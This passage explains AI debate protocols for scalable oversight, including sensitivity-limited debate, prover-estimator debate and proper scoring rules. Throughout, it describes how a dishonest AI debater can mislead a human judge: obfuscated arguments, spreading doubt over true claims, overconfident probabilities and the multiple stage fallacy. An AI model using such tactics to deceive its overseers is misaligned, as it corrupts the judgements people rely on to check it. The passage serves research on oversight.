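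In the two larger trees, the debaters hardly disagreed at the leaves. The biggest gap was between a probability of about 100% and one of 96%. But if an argument needs 30 steps and each has an independent 4% chance of being wrong, the whole argument has only a 29% chance of being right. To side with the honest debater at a leaf, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano think is probably too much to expect. A dishonest debater can therefore express a slight doubt about each step of a true argument and then object that the argument is long.

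The objection also depends on the error rate per step, which is usually what the debaters disagree about. For 64 independent steps, lowering the rate from 1% to 0.1% raises the chance that they are all right from 53% to 94%. A computer-checked proof can have far more steps, and its length is no reason for doubt, because the computer almost never makes a mistake. The objection is stronger when each step relies on a person's judgement, for example about whether a source is reliable.

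The preface paradox points to a better objection. An author may be right that their book contains errors, but one wrong date seldom refutes the book's thesis. Whether the thesis fails depends on how many statements are wrong, and which ones. An honest debater can therefore argue that the conclusion is fragile, meaning that a few errors would overturn it.

### How to measure fragility

Researchers measure an argument's fragility by its sensitivity, written ρ. If each subclaim in an argument with sensitivity ρ has at most a small chance ε of being wrong, the chance that errors overturn the conclusion is at most ρ × ε, however the errors are correlated. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) calls an argument with this property ρ-stable.

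An argument that needs all of its n subclaims has sensitivity n. With 64 subclaims and a 1% chance of error in each, the conclusion has up to a 64% chance of failing, the worst case calculated above. An argument that needs only a majority of its subclaims has a sensitivity of about 4 when two-thirds of them are true. With the same 1% chance of error in each subclaim, its conclusion has at most about a 4% chance of failing.

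This number is the same as one that complexity theorists already used, the fractional block sensitivity. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, build a debate protocol on it. Call a set of subclaims a sensitive block if reversing the answers to all of them would reverse the conclusion. Now give each sensitive block B a weight w_B of zero or more, with the restriction that the blocks containing any one subclaim can't have a total weight above 1. The sensitivity is the largest total weight possible:

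maximise Σ w_B over all sensitive blocks B, where for every subclaim i the weights of the blocks containing i add up to at most 1

If an argument needs all n of its subclaims, each subclaim is a sensitive block by itself. Each can have a weight of 1, for a total of n.

Li and colleagues illustrate the majority case with a claim that counts as true if most of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Suppose a debater says that 66 of 99 papers support the claim. At least 17 of the 66 would have to be wrong to reduce support to 49 and remove the majority. A sensitive block therefore contains at least 17 supporting papers, and the best solution divides the weight equally among all the sets of exactly 17. Each paper can carry a total weight of at most 1, and each unit of weight on a set counts against all 17 of its papers, so the total is 66/17, or about 3.9.

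There is a second way to calculate the same number, which mathematicians call the dual linear program. Give each subclaim i a weight t_i of zero or more, so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1, and make the overall total as small as possible:

minimise Σ t_i over all subclaims i, where for every sensitive block B the weights t_i of its members add up to at least 1

In the example, each of the 66 supporting papers gets a weight of 1/17, and the other 33 get zero. The total is again 66/17. A standard theorem guarantees that the two calculations always agree.

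A critic can also use the dual weights to choose which subclaim to challenge. If the majority claim is false, at least 17 of the 66 papers listed as supporting it don't support it, so a critic who picks one of the 66 at random has at least a 26% chance of picking a false subclaim. The table shows how this chance changes with the number of papers listed as supporting the claim.

| Papers said to support the claim, out of 99 | Errors needed to overturn the majority | Sensitivity | Critic's chance of picking a false subclaim if the claim is false |
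|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | at least 2% |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 | at least 11% |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | at least 26% |
| 75 | 26 | 2.9 | at least 35% |
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | at least 51% |

The weights can be unequal. Suppose the claim also depends on the subclaim that the papers measured the right quantity. That subclaim is a sensitive block by itself, so it gets a weight of 1 and the total rises to about 4.9. The critic should then examine it about 20% of the time and each supporting paper about 1.2% of the time.

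### A protocol that limits fragility

In the protocol of Li and colleagues, one debater, the prover, makes the argument and breaks it down, and the other is its critic. Before they start, everyone agrees on a limit ρ, on the number of levels d, and on a rule for working out a claim's answer from the answers to its subclaims, such as a majority vote. The debate then goes as follows:

1. The prover answers the question.
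2. It breaks its claim into subclaims and answers each one. If those answers don't produce its answer to the claim, it loses.
3. The critic solves the dual linear program. If the sensitivity is above ρ, the prover loses.
4. Otherwise the critic picks one subclaim at random, with probabilities proportional to the dual weights.
5. The debaters repeat steps 2 to 4 on that subclaim until they have gone down d levels. The judge then checks a single leaf, and the prover wins if its answer there is right.

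The critic uses only the structure of the argument and the prover's answers, so it never has to know which subclaim is false. An honest debater can therefore play this role perfectly when it knows the conclusion is false but can't find the flaw, which it couldn't do in the original game.

Suppose the prover's answer to the current claim is wrong, and let B be the set of subclaims that the prover has answered wrongly. Correcting all the answers in B would change the answer to the claim from wrong to right, so B is a sensitive block and its dual weights add up to at least 1. Since the weights of all the subclaims add up to at most ρ, the critic picks a member of B with probability at least 1/ρ. The prover's answer to that subclaim is also wrong, so the same reasoning applies one level down. After d levels, the judge is looking at a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ^d.

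With ρ = 4 and d = 3, a dishonest prover has at least a 1 in 64 chance of losing each run. If the debaters repeat the debate 191 times, they have at least a 95% chance of catching it. An honest prover never loses a run if it can answer every subclaim and its argument stays within the limit, so one loss is enough to reject an answer. If each claim has 99 subclaims, the full tree has 970,299 leaves, and the judge checks at most 191 of them.

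These savings disappear when an argument needs all of its parts. In the running example, every split produces two subclaims that are both needed, so the sensitivity is 2 at each of the six levels, which multiplies to 2^6 = 64. The argument stays within a limit of ρ = 2 at every level, but each run has only a 1 in 64 chance of catching the false leaf, the same as picking a leaf at random. Checking the leaves one by one would be faster, reaching a 95% chance of catching the false leaf after 61 checks. The judge therefore has to limit the number of levels as well as ρ, because together they determine how many runs are needed.

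A limit of this kind separates the two arguments about RSA-2048. The dishonest debater needs about 1,000 halvings to reach single candidates for a factor. Every half has to be free of factors, so the total sensitivity is about 2^1000, and no judge could carry out that many runs. The honest debater's primality test also needs every step to be correct, but it has only about 2,000 multiplications, and a computer can repeat them all.

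A dishonest critic can't win by calling a robust argument fragile, because the judge can have a computer calculate the argument's sensitivity. For a majority vote, the calculation takes one line. For an irregular rule with many subclaims, it may be slow, because the number of possible blocks of subclaims doubles with each extra subclaim. The calculation doesn't protect a robust argument against a plain complaint about length.

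Li and colleagues treat the judge's answer at a leaf as correct by definition. If the judge instead made a random mistake on one leaf in 100, an honest prover would complete all 191 runs without a loss only 15% of the time. The judge would then have to compare loss rates, about 1% per run for an honest prover and at least 2.5% for a dishonest one, and would need several hundred runs to tell them apart. In the physics debates, judge error would have been a more serious obstacle than the number of leaves, because a judge could work through a tree of 60 or 100 nodes but could not be 99% confident about each one.

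### Why a cleverer protocol would not help much

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that learns about the judge's opinions only by asking can do much better. Suppose that an argument has d levels, the sensitivity is at least ρ at every node, and every leaf asks a different question. Getting the right answer with probability at least 1 − δ then takes at least (1 − 2δ) × ρ^d checks. For ρ = 4, d = 3 and 95% reliability, that is 58 checks, compared with the protocol's 191 runs. This holds even if the checker sees the whole tree, has an honest critic's help and chooses each check based on the previous results.

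The proof uses the first set of weights, those on blocks. Sensitivities multiply from level to level, so across the whole tree the blocks' weights total at least ρ^d, while the weights of the blocks containing any one leaf total at most 1. Therefore, no matter how a checker distributes m checks over the leaves, some sensitive block receives at most m/ρ^d of them on average. Suppose a second judge disagrees with the first about every leaf in that block and about nothing else. This reverses the right conclusion, but the checker sees a difference only if it checks a leaf in the block.

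This depends on the assumption that the judge is a black box, meaning that the checker can put questions to it but one answer reveals nothing about the next. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) shows how much can change without that assumption, in cases where a polynomial of low degree gives all the answers. Two different polynomials of degree k agree on at most k points, so if a prover commits to a false one, a check at a random point in a very large range will almost certainly expose it. In the paper's protocol for this case, the checker asks for only one answer, although the guarantee holds only against provers with limited computing power. People can convert a database into this form, but Li and colleagues doubt that anyone could do the same for human judgement, which would mean "reading the code" behind it.

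Chen and colleagues also do without the second debater. They show that a single untrusted prover is enough when a small fraction of wrong answers can't change the result, because the checker can then test a random sample. Their condition is a special case of low sensitivity where every answer gets the same weight. They cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no such method covers every computation. The obstacle is that a result may depend on every answer being right, and a judge faces it with or without a debate.

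### True arguments that are too fragile

A limit on sensitivity stops a dishonest debater from winning with an obfuscated argument, but it also prevents honest wins that rest on a true but fragile argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their own protocol, prover-estimator debate, rules out some "delicate, yet correct arguments". They say the protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe, because a false answer loses with or without it.

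That leaves much of the original problem unsolved, as Barnes argues in a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen and Irving's post summarising the protocol. She writes that a judge could always get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, and that the difficulty was getting it without also rejecting honest arguments. She doesn't think the protocol solves the examples in *Debate update*. In that report, she and Christiano had already concluded that people can trust an argument only if a random search would find its flaws, either because the argument is small or because it would take many flaws to make it wrong. They believed that many important decisions can't be justified by such arguments. The result of Li and colleagues implies that trusting an argument this way requires roughly ρ^d random checks.

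Mathematical proofs are the most obvious fragile arguments, because one false lemma is enough to ruin a proof. They are also the easiest fragile arguments to defend, because their fragility no longer matters once a computer has checked them in Lean.

Long arguments whose steps need human judgement are harder to defend against this objection. A lawyer may need ten separate findings of fact to win a case, and a forecaster may predict an outcome that requires ten things to happen in turn. If the steps are independent and each is 90% likely, there is about a 35% chance that all ten hold. In such cases the objection is often right that nobody should be confident of the conclusion based on this argument. Li and colleagues think people should be very suspicious of any argument that depends on every piece of evidence and also relies on fuzzy judgement at each step. But the conclusion may still be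 true, and the honest debater may know it for reasons that it can't turn into a less fragile argument.

### Whether independent evidence can repair them

The usual remedy is redundancy. Chen and colleagues suggest rephrasing a question or asking several people, then taking the majority answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a technique that goes back to John von Neumann to prove that redundancy can work under certain conditions. Each question the judge has to answer must have enough other questions that bear on the same point, and each of those must be very likely to be answered correctly, however the rest are answered. A majority vote among them can then replace the original question, and the new version of the problem has a stable argument.

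Redundancy works well against a judge's random mistakes. Suppose an argument needs 64 steps and the judge misreads one piece of evidence in ten. With one piece of evidence per step, the judge gets all 64 steps right about once in 850 attempts. With nine independent pieces per step and a majority vote, the judge gets a given step wrong less than once in 1,000 attempts, and gets all 64 right at least 94% of the time.

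The extra evidence helps much less against a single false step that nobody can find. Suppose one of the 64 steps is false, so that at least five of its nine pieces of evidence are bad. A piece chosen at random from all 576 is then bad with a probability of at least 5 in 576, or about 1 in 115. Without the extra evidence, the chance of picking the false step was 1 in 64. The sensitivity has risen from 64 to about 115, because the evidence for the other 63 steps doesn't help to test the false one. The theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues doesn't rule this out, because it guarantees a different kind of stability, with a bound of 1/2, whereas the sensitivity that Li and colleagues limit is at least 1 whenever any set of errors could overturn the conclusion.

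To lower the sensitivity, the honest debater needs independent evidence that supports the conclusion itself through shorter arguments. If nine independent observations support the conclusion directly and a majority of them is enough, the sensitivity is 1.8. If the debater needs a four-step argument to get from each observation to the conclusion, the sensitivity is 7.2. Nine independent arguments of 64 steps each would bring it back to 115.

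Some of the physics problems can probably be argued from several independent lines of evidence. For the floating ice cube with an air bubble, a debater could argue from the weight of the displaced water, then consider a cube that is nearly all bubble, and then describe what happens in a kitchen experiment. Barnes says in her comments that the honest debaters in the OpenAI trials may not have used the right tactics, and could perhaps have built more stable arguments by relying more on independent lines of evidence. Nobody has checked how many of those questions they could have won that way.

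In principle, an honest debater could also rewrite its argument in an error-correcting form, so that one false step would show up in many places. In the same discussion, Irving mentions a trick of this kind that uses polynomials to create as much independent evidence as anyone could want. He calls it silly because the debater would face questions about the rewritten problem that it cannot answer. The protocols therefore require the prover to know the answer to every subclaim it puts forward.

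A dishonest debater can imitate the remedy by presenting one source in many forms. Sixty-six papers that rely on the same flawed dataset look like a comfortable majority, and a judge who can't see the flaw in one won't see it in the others. Brown-Cohen and colleagues warn that their protocol doesn't check independence and that nobody can establish it just by asking the judge more questions. Establishing it requires understanding how the evidence was produced. If the evidence isn't independent, the majority vote may be wrong, so an honest debater who relies on redundancy to win makes the judge depend on an assumption that a dishonest debater can exploit.

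### Two candidate hard cases

Barnes thinks it is easy to find things that a debater knows but can't support with a compact, stable argument, although they may be rare. Her example, which she credits to Christiano, is unsupervised translation, where a model learns to translate between two languages from text in each, without translated examples. The model may have high confidence in its translation of a sentence because of faint patterns across millions of other sentences. A judge who knows only one of the languages can't assess those patterns one at a time, and a short list of the strongest might not be convincing.

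She adds that compactness and stability trade off against each other, because a debater can often make an argument more stable by adding evidence, but this makes the tree larger. She would measure a tree by how quickly a judge exploring it learns which debater is dishonest. By that standard, a large tree of weak but independent clues could be better than a small tree in which everything depends on one subtle step.

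Jacob Pfau, who also works on debate, proposes a test case in the same discussion: "Does this textbook use theorem Y to prove theorem X?" Only the debaters can see the proof, not the judge. A dishonest debater can avoid mathematical errors by presenting a correct proof of X that isn't the one in the book. The honest debater then has to argue that one proof is more natural or clearer than the other, which is a matter of taste developed by reading many proofs. Pfau says it is unclear what independent evidence would look like here. He suggests building a dataset of such questions to measure how often debaters can find stable arguments, because the questions resemble the research advice people would like from AI systems, such as which experiment to run next.

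## Asking for probabilities on each subclaim

The judge can ask both debaters to put a probability on every subclaim, because whether an argument is too long or too fragile depends on how likely each step is to be wrong. Irving and colleagues suggested this in 2018 for arguments that combine many weak pieces of evidence into a strong case. Their game lets a debater win by exposing one flawed point, which is unfair to such arguments because each piece is easy to fault. If a debater says that a piece of evidence is only 60% reliable, its opponent has to show that 60% is too high, not just that the evidence is sometimes wrong.

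Barnes describes a similar rule for whole answers in her interview with Filan. A debater who is unsure can say that the answer is probably one thing but might be another. This hedged answer can beat a confident one if the debater shows that the confidence is excessive.

The honest debater in the 64-leaf example benefits too. It can state its actual belief, that each leaf is about 98.5% likely to be true, instead of picking one to attack.

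### What the opponent has to claim

Suppose the opponent wants the judge to be 95% sure of the conclusion. If the 64 leaves are independent and the opponent gives each the same probability p, then p^64 must be at least 0.95. The opponent therefore has to claim about 99.92% certainty on every leaf, or one error in 1,250. The judge can then ask what justifies so much certainty. If a leaf relies on an encyclopedia entry or someone's reading of a diagram, the opponent will struggle to answer.

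However, an honest debater defending a true argument with 64 leaves also has to claim 99.92% for each one. The figures show how much certainty the argument needs, but not whether that certainty is justified.

The opponent can also deny that the leaves are independent. If they are all true or all false together, 95% on each supports 95% on the conclusion. To deal with this, the judge has to ask for a different kind of probability.

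### Why the answers must be conditional

The honest debater also needs a way to say how the subclaims depend on each other. Barnes and Christiano consider an opponent whose case needs two claims, A and B. The honest debater is confident that they can't both be true but doesn't know which is false. If it gives each a 50% chance of being true, a judge who multiplies the figures will think there is a 25% chance that both are true, even though the debater thinks there is no chance of that.

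Barnes and Christiano's solution is for both debaters to go through the opponent's claims in order and give a probability for each, assuming the opponent was right about the earlier ones. The honest debater then says that A is 50% likely, and that B is 0% likely given A. The product is zero, which is the probability it actually assigns to A and B both being true.

In the 64-leaf example, giving each leaf a separate probability of 98.5% also makes the conclusion look more likely than the honest debater thinks it is. The debater's conditional probabilities fall as it goes down the list, because each leaf it assumes to be true makes the remaining ones more likely to be false.

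| Leaf | Honest debater's probability, assuming all earlier leaves are true | Opponent's probability, on the same assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.5% | 99.92% |
| 33 | 97.2% | 99.92% |
| 49 | 94.8% | 99.92% |
| 61 | 86.4% | 99.92% |
| 64 | 77.1% | 99.92% |

The honest debater's 64 figures multiply to 5% and the opponent's to 95%. Because each figure is conditional on the earlier leaves being true, the product is the probability that every leaf is true, whether or not the leaves are independent. So the opponent gains nothing by claiming that its leaves are all true or all false together. It would then have to give 95% for the first leaf and 100% for the rest, and the honest debater would know exactly where to look.

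The debaters disagree by about 1.4 percentage points on the first leaf and by 23 on the last. To test the larger disagreement fairly, the judge has to check the other 63 leaves before leaf 64, because the honest debater's 77% applies only if those leaves are all true. The honest debater thinks there is just a 6.5% chance of that. A judge who checked only leaf 64 would usually find it true and would wrongly mark the honest debater down.

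Specialists can also confuse separate and conditional probabilities. In the protocol designed by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, one debater only estimates probabilities. They had to correct their main theorem because an earlier version defined stability using conditional probabilities. The corrected definition uses separate ones.

### Why counting wins rewards overconfidence

Once both debaters have stated their probabilities, the judge needs a way to compare them. If the judge checked a subclaim and declared the debater whose figure was closer to the result the winner, debaters trained to win as often as possible would learn to exaggerate, as Barnes and Christiano show. Suppose a subclaim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest one says 99.99%. The dishonest debater's figure is closer whenever the subclaim turns out to be true, so the dishonest debater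 wins 98% of the time.

Barnes and Christiano instead train debaters to maximize their expected score under a proper scoring rule, which scores probabilities so that a debater expects to do best by stating its real belief. One such rule is the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the debater gave to what turned out to be true. Scores are zero or below, and higher is better.

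| Stated probability | Score if the subclaim is true (98% of the time) | Score if it is false (2% of the time) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | −0.020 | −3.912 | −0.098 |
| 99.99% | −0.0001 | −9.210 | −0.184 |

The overconfident debater gains about 0.02 whenever the subclaim is true and loses about 5.3 when it is false. On average, it does worse.

The same holds for any other figure the debater might state. If the real chance is p and the debater says q, its expected score is:

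p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

The slope of this expression is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only when q equals p. The expected score is highest there, so the debater does best by honestly reporting p.

Barnes and Christiano informally describe the comparison as the amount of evidence for one debater over the other. In the example, a true subclaim favours the overconfident debater by odds of only 1.02 to 1 (0.9999 divided by 0.98), while a false one favours the honest debater by 200 to 1 (0.02 divided by 0.0001).

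The Brier score, another proper scoring rule, squares the gap between the stated probability and the result, counting true as 1 and false as 0, so lower is better. The honest debater still scores better here, but only slightly, with 0.0196 against 0.0200. The logarithmic score is more useful for leaves that are nearly certain, because its penalty for a wrong answer keeps growing as the debater approaches 100%. The penalty is infinite at exactly 100%, so developers would have to forbid that answer or cap the penalty, and a cap would again reward some exaggeration.

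### Many debates, or only one

A proper scoring rule gives honest debaters higher scores on average, but the overconfident debater in the example still has a 98% chance of scoring higher in any one debate. The honest debater pulls ahead the first time a subclaim turns out to be false. The chance that this has happened is just over half after 35 subclaims of this kind and reaches 95% after 149.

Progress is even slower in the 64-leaf example. Suppose the honest debater's 95% confidence is well calibrated and the judge checks one random leaf per debate. If the honest debater gives each leaf a probability of 98.5% and its opponent gives each 99.92%, the honest debater needs about 200 debates to have a 95% chance of being ahead.

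That is not an obstacle in training if a model learns from its average score over thousands of debates, but it is a serious problem for a judge deciding a single question. In that case, a single clean leaf slightly favours the wrong side.

### Judges who can't tell 99% from 99.9%

Each score depends on the judge's verdict at the leaf, which may be wrong. Suppose the judge errs on one leaf in 100. A debater gets the best expected score by predicting the verdict, so it should say 99% even when it is certain that a leaf is true. If it does this on all 64 leaves of a true argument, the probabilities multiply to 53%. The scoring rule therefore rewards an honest debater for understating its confidence in a conclusion it knows is true.

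The judge may also have to decide which debater's probability is more reasonable without being able to check the leaf. Over 64 leaves, the difference between 99% and 99.9% per leaf can change the conclusion from close to a coin toss to very likely. Irving and colleagues warned in 2018 that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) measured how well human judges' confidence matched their accuracy. The judges' Brier score improved from 0.272 before a debate to 0.231 after it. After advice from a single AI arguing one side, it worsened from 0.266 to 0.335, and the judges were especially overconfident when they reported high confidence. Someone who said 50% every time would score 0.25. Debate took the judges from slightly worse than that to slightly better, which is not nearly enough to tell 99% from 99.9%.

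AI debaters can be badly calibrated too. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten language models argue about policy in 60 debates. After each of three speeches, each model privately gave its chance of winning. The average started at 73% and rose to 83%, and in 62% of the debates both sides finished above 75%. When models debated copies of themselves and the prompt told them that their chance was exactly 50%, their average still rose from 50% to 57%. These were models from 2025 or earlier, and they were estimating their chance of winning rather than the chance that a subclaim was true. Prasad and Nguyen also didn't train them on a proper scoring rule, which is the remedy that Barnes and Christiano propose.

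Correcting models' confidence figures afterwards helps somewhat. In *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (2025), pairs of models debated test questions, and their raw confidence often failed to show which one was right. In debates between GPT-4o-mini and Phi on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, accuracy was 80.1% with raw confidence and 83.5% with Platt scaling, which adjusts a model's confidence to match its past accuracy. But another correction method left GPT-4o-mini much less confident than Phi even when GPT-4o-mini was right.

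### Doubt spread evenly over every leaf

A debater that knows nothing can copy the honest debater's evenly spread doubt. It can give the conclusion a 5% chance and calculate the honest column of the table above from that number. Within one debate, the judge cannot tell the two debaters apart by their probabilities.

Checking leaves over many debates exposes the bluff slowly. Suppose a debater gives every conclusion it attacks a 5% chance of being true, but half of them are true. A random leaf is then false 0.8% of the time, while the debater's figures imply 1.5%. If the judge checks one leaf per debate, it takes about 1,500 debates on average to reach odds of 20 to 1 that half of the conclusions are true rather than 5%.

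The judge learns much faster by scoring the 5% directly on questions with known answers. It needs about four such questions on average to reach the same odds. It therefore makes sense to ask for a probability on the conclusion as well as on each leaf, and to mix such questions into the training. This method has the same weakness as any track record.

A proper scoring rule also rewards a debater for knowing more about where the flaw is. If the honest debater could narrow the flaw down to 8 of the 64 leaves, it would give each of those about a 12% chance of being false and the others no chance. Its expected score on a random leaf would rise from −0.077 to −0.046. The debater would get this higher score without identifying the false leaf, whereas the original rules gave no credit for partial knowledge.

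### The multiple stage fallacy

A dishonest debater can also use stated probabilities to attack a true claim. It insists on dividing the claim into many steps and gives each one a probability that sounds reasonable but is a little too low. Yudkowsky named this pattern in his 2016 essay *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* and illustrated it with a forecast about Donald Trump.

In August 2015, the election forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, and gave him a 50% chance at each. Multiplying these gives 1.6%, which Silver reported as 2%. By late March 2016, Trump had survived four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of surviving the last two, but prediction markets put it at about 75%. According to the entry *Multiple stage fallacy*, that corresponds to roughly an 80% chance of collecting enough delegates and then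 a 90% chance of winning at the convention.

Yudkowsky identifies three mistakes behind such forecasts. People multiply separate probabilities when they should use conditional ones, and even those who know this adjust too little when they only imagine the earlier stages going well. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also prefer middling probabilities, so anyone can make almost any outcome look unlikely by listing enough stages, which a motivated sceptic will be tempted to do.

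The number of stages can also be arbitrary, as Scientific American's *Are Statistics Still Useful in Politics?* says of Silver's six. Yaneer Bar-Yam and Taeer Bar-Yam argue in *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking* that treating the stages as independent leads to contradictions, because every candidate faces difficulties. If 17 candidates each had to survive six stages with a 50% chance at each, their chances of winning would add up to only 27%, although one of them has to win.

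A debate about a true claim can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the claim should get a probability of 95% and the debaters divide it into 20 steps. Each step then needs an average probability of about 99.7%. Many judges will find 95% per step more sensible, but accepting that for all 20 steps leaves the claim with a 36% chance.

Yudkowsky recommends never reasoning in stages. The worst example he gave was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work, meaning that doctors could one day revive people frozen after death. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that he had used conditional probabilities throughout and considered the other routes to revival too unlikely to matter. He had also wanted cryonics to work. But he conceded that it is hard to fully imagine what one would believe after seeing the earlier steps succeed. His first version had also included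 many "other" ways to fail, which together made up a 75% chance of failure.

Kaufman still defends the method. He argues that someone estimating the chance of a large, uncertain event in one go has little to base the estimate on, and that going through the steps helps prevent overoptimistic plans. He says businesses predict how many people will become customers much better when they estimate each step along the way. A comment under Yudkowsky's essay quotes a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, who recalled that the top forecasters there used the method all the time. Neither side offers a systematic comparison, but Kaufman's position is more useful for debate, which requires breaking claims into parts.

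Requiring conditional probabilities deals with the first mistake in principle, although debaters may still adjust too little. For the second, the debater defending the claim can point out any step that its conclusion doesn't need. The logarithmic score helps with the third, because the logarithms of conditional probabilities add up to the logarithm of their product. A debater's total score on a true claim therefore depends only on the probability its figures imply for the whole claim, however many steps there are. If the judge checks all 20 steps in the example and finds them true, the debater that said 95% each time scores −1.03 in total, while one whose figures multiply to 95% scores −0.05.

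*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* explains that the trick also works in reverse. Someone can make an event look likely by listing many ways it could happen and slightly overestimating the probability of each. An honest debater who objects to a 64-leaf argument without locating the flaw makes a case of the same form, because the objection amounts to a list of 64 unlikely ways the argument could fail. A judge who dismissed every long list of small doubts would therefore dismiss the honest debater's too.

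## Making the opponent find the error in one's estimates

An honest debater that slightly doubts every subclaim does badly when the rules make it choose one to attack. Prover-estimator debate, the protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, makes the honest debater's opponent choose instead. The prover makes an argument and breaks it into subclaims, and the estimator only says how likely each one is to be true. The prover then has to find a wrong estimate and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither debater knows where the flaw is, the prover can only guess, so the honest estimator is no longer at a disadvantage for not knowing.

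Brown-Cohen and Irving compare this to reviewing software. A programmer submits a change that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The reviewer is fairly sure that it contains bugs but can't find one, and the programmer probably doesn't know where they are either. The reviewer can give each part a low probability of working. The programmer then has to show that one of these probabilities is unreasonable, for instance with tests that cover that part.

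### The rules, round by round

In the version from July 2026, everyone agrees beforehand on the number of levels d and on a limit ρ for the argument's sensitivity, the number that measures how easily small errors in subclaims overturn a conclusion. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the claim is true. A random draw, which neither debater controls, turns that probability into a yes or a no. The prover gets a small opening reward if the draw agrees with its answer. Each round then has six steps:

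1. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. The prover breaks the claim into q subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a joint distribution, which is a probability for every combination of true and false answers to the subclaims. Three subclaims have eight combinations.
4. A random draw picks one combination according to those probabilities, and an agreed rule works out whether the claim would then be true.
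5. The prover gets a consistency reward, proportional to the gap between the result of the draw (1 for true, 0 for false) and the estimator's earlier probability for the claim. The reward is negative if the gap is in the opposite direction from the one the prover named, and zero if the prover said "about right".
6. The prover picks a subclaim for the next round. The estimator's probability for it, worked out from the joint distribution, is now the one in dispute.

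After d rounds the debaters reach a leaf. The prover again says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and the judge's answer replaces the random draw. A copy of the prover that hasn't seen the debate supplies the evidence for the leaf, so the prover can't tailor it to the dispute.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The consistency reward stops the estimator from contradicting its earlier estimates. If it gives a claim a 10% chance and its estimates for the subclaims then imply 60%, a prover who said 10% was too low gains half a point on average, multiplied by the scale for that round. The scale grows by a factor of ρ each round. It is 1 for the judge's check, 1/ρ for the last round, 1/ρ² for the round before that, and 1/ρ^(d+1) for the opening reward.

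### Eight subclaims and one hidden flaw

Suppose the 64-leaf argument consists of eight subclaims with eight leaves each, and the conclusion needs all of them. The conclusion and one leaf are false, but neither debater knows which leaf. To keep the numbers simple, suppose also that the estimator is certain, rather than 95% sure, that the conclusion is false. Since every part is needed, the sensitivity is 8 at both levels, and the debaters use ρ = 8.

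The prover says the conclusion is true. The estimator gives it a 0% chance, so the draw comes out false and the prover gets no opening reward.

In round one, the prover says 0% is too low and presents its eight subclaims. The estimator replies that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Every draw from this distribution contains a false subclaim, so the conclusion is always false. That matches the estimator's 0%, and the prover again gets nothing.

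The prover now has to pick a subclaim whose estimated probability of being true is wrong. Each estimate is 87.5%. The subclaim it picks is probably true, in which case the estimate is too low, but only by 12.5 percentage points.

In round two, the prover calls 87.5% too low and presents the eight leaves below the subclaim. The estimator gives an 87.5% chance that all eight are true and splits the remaining 12.5% equally among the eight cases where exactly one is false. The draw makes the subclaim true 87.5% of the time, as the estimator had said, so the prover's average consistency reward is zero. Each leaf now has an estimate of 63/64, or 98.4%.

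The prover picks a leaf and says the estimate is too low, and the judge checks the leaf. In 63 cases out of 64 the leaf is true and the prover gains 1/64, and in the remaining case it is false and the prover loses 63/64. The prover's expected gain from its false argument is therefore zero. With q subclaims per level, the prover can usually find an error of only 1/q at the first level and 1/q² at the second, and it gains nothing on average from either.

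The estimator needs the joint distribution for this. If it had given only eight separate probabilities of 87.5%, and the draw had treated them as independent, all eight subclaims would have come out true 34% of the time. The prover, which had claimed that 0% was too low, would then have received the difference.

As with proper scoring rules, a single debate of this kind would mislead a spectator, because the lying prover comes out slightly ahead about 86% of the time. Its losses are much larger.

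### Spreading doubt over a true argument

A dishonest estimator can try the same tactic on a true argument. Suppose all 64 leaves are true and the estimator still gives the conclusion a 0% chance. It can go back to telling the truth at any point, but each way of doing so costs it the same:

- If it admits in round one that all eight subclaims are true, it has contradicted its 0%. The gap is 1 and the scale is 1/64.
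- If it spreads doubt in round one and admits in round two that the leaves are all true, the gap is 1/8 and the scale is 1/8.
- If it spreads doubt to the end, the judge finds a true leaf that the estimator had put at 63/64. The gap is 1/64 and the scale is 1.

The estimator loses 1/64 in each case. If it had conceded at the start that the conclusion was true, it would have lost only the opening reward of 1/512, so it does best by telling the truth. The rewards grow from round to round because a lying estimator can make its error up to ρ times smaller at each level, and the growth cancels that out.

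The limit has to suit the argument, however. The table shows what the honest prover earns from this true argument under different limits.

| Limit ρ in the protocol | Prover's payoff if the estimator concedes at once | Prover's payoff if the estimator spreads doubt to the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/8 | 1/64 |
| 4 | 1/64 | 1/64 |
| 8 | 1/512 | 1/64 |

With a limit of 2, the estimator does better by doubting the true argument than by conceding. A limit of 8 removes that incentive but reduces the guaranteed reward for honesty to 1/512, which is a weak training signal. The lying prover's payoff in the earlier example has a standard deviation of about 0.13, so even its average over 4,500 debates would have a standard error of about 1/512.

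Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove completeness in general. An honest prover expects at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any estimator, however powerful, if the prover knows the right answer to every subclaim it makes and its argument has a sensitivity of at most ρ at every step. If each condition fails on at most a fraction γ of questions, the guarantee holds on at least a fraction 1 − 2γ of them.

### Estimates that the prover can't tell from the truth

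Soundness is harder to prove, because a real argument can hide its flaws less evenly than the example does. For every strategy the prover might use, Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that some estimator keeps the prover's average payoff below

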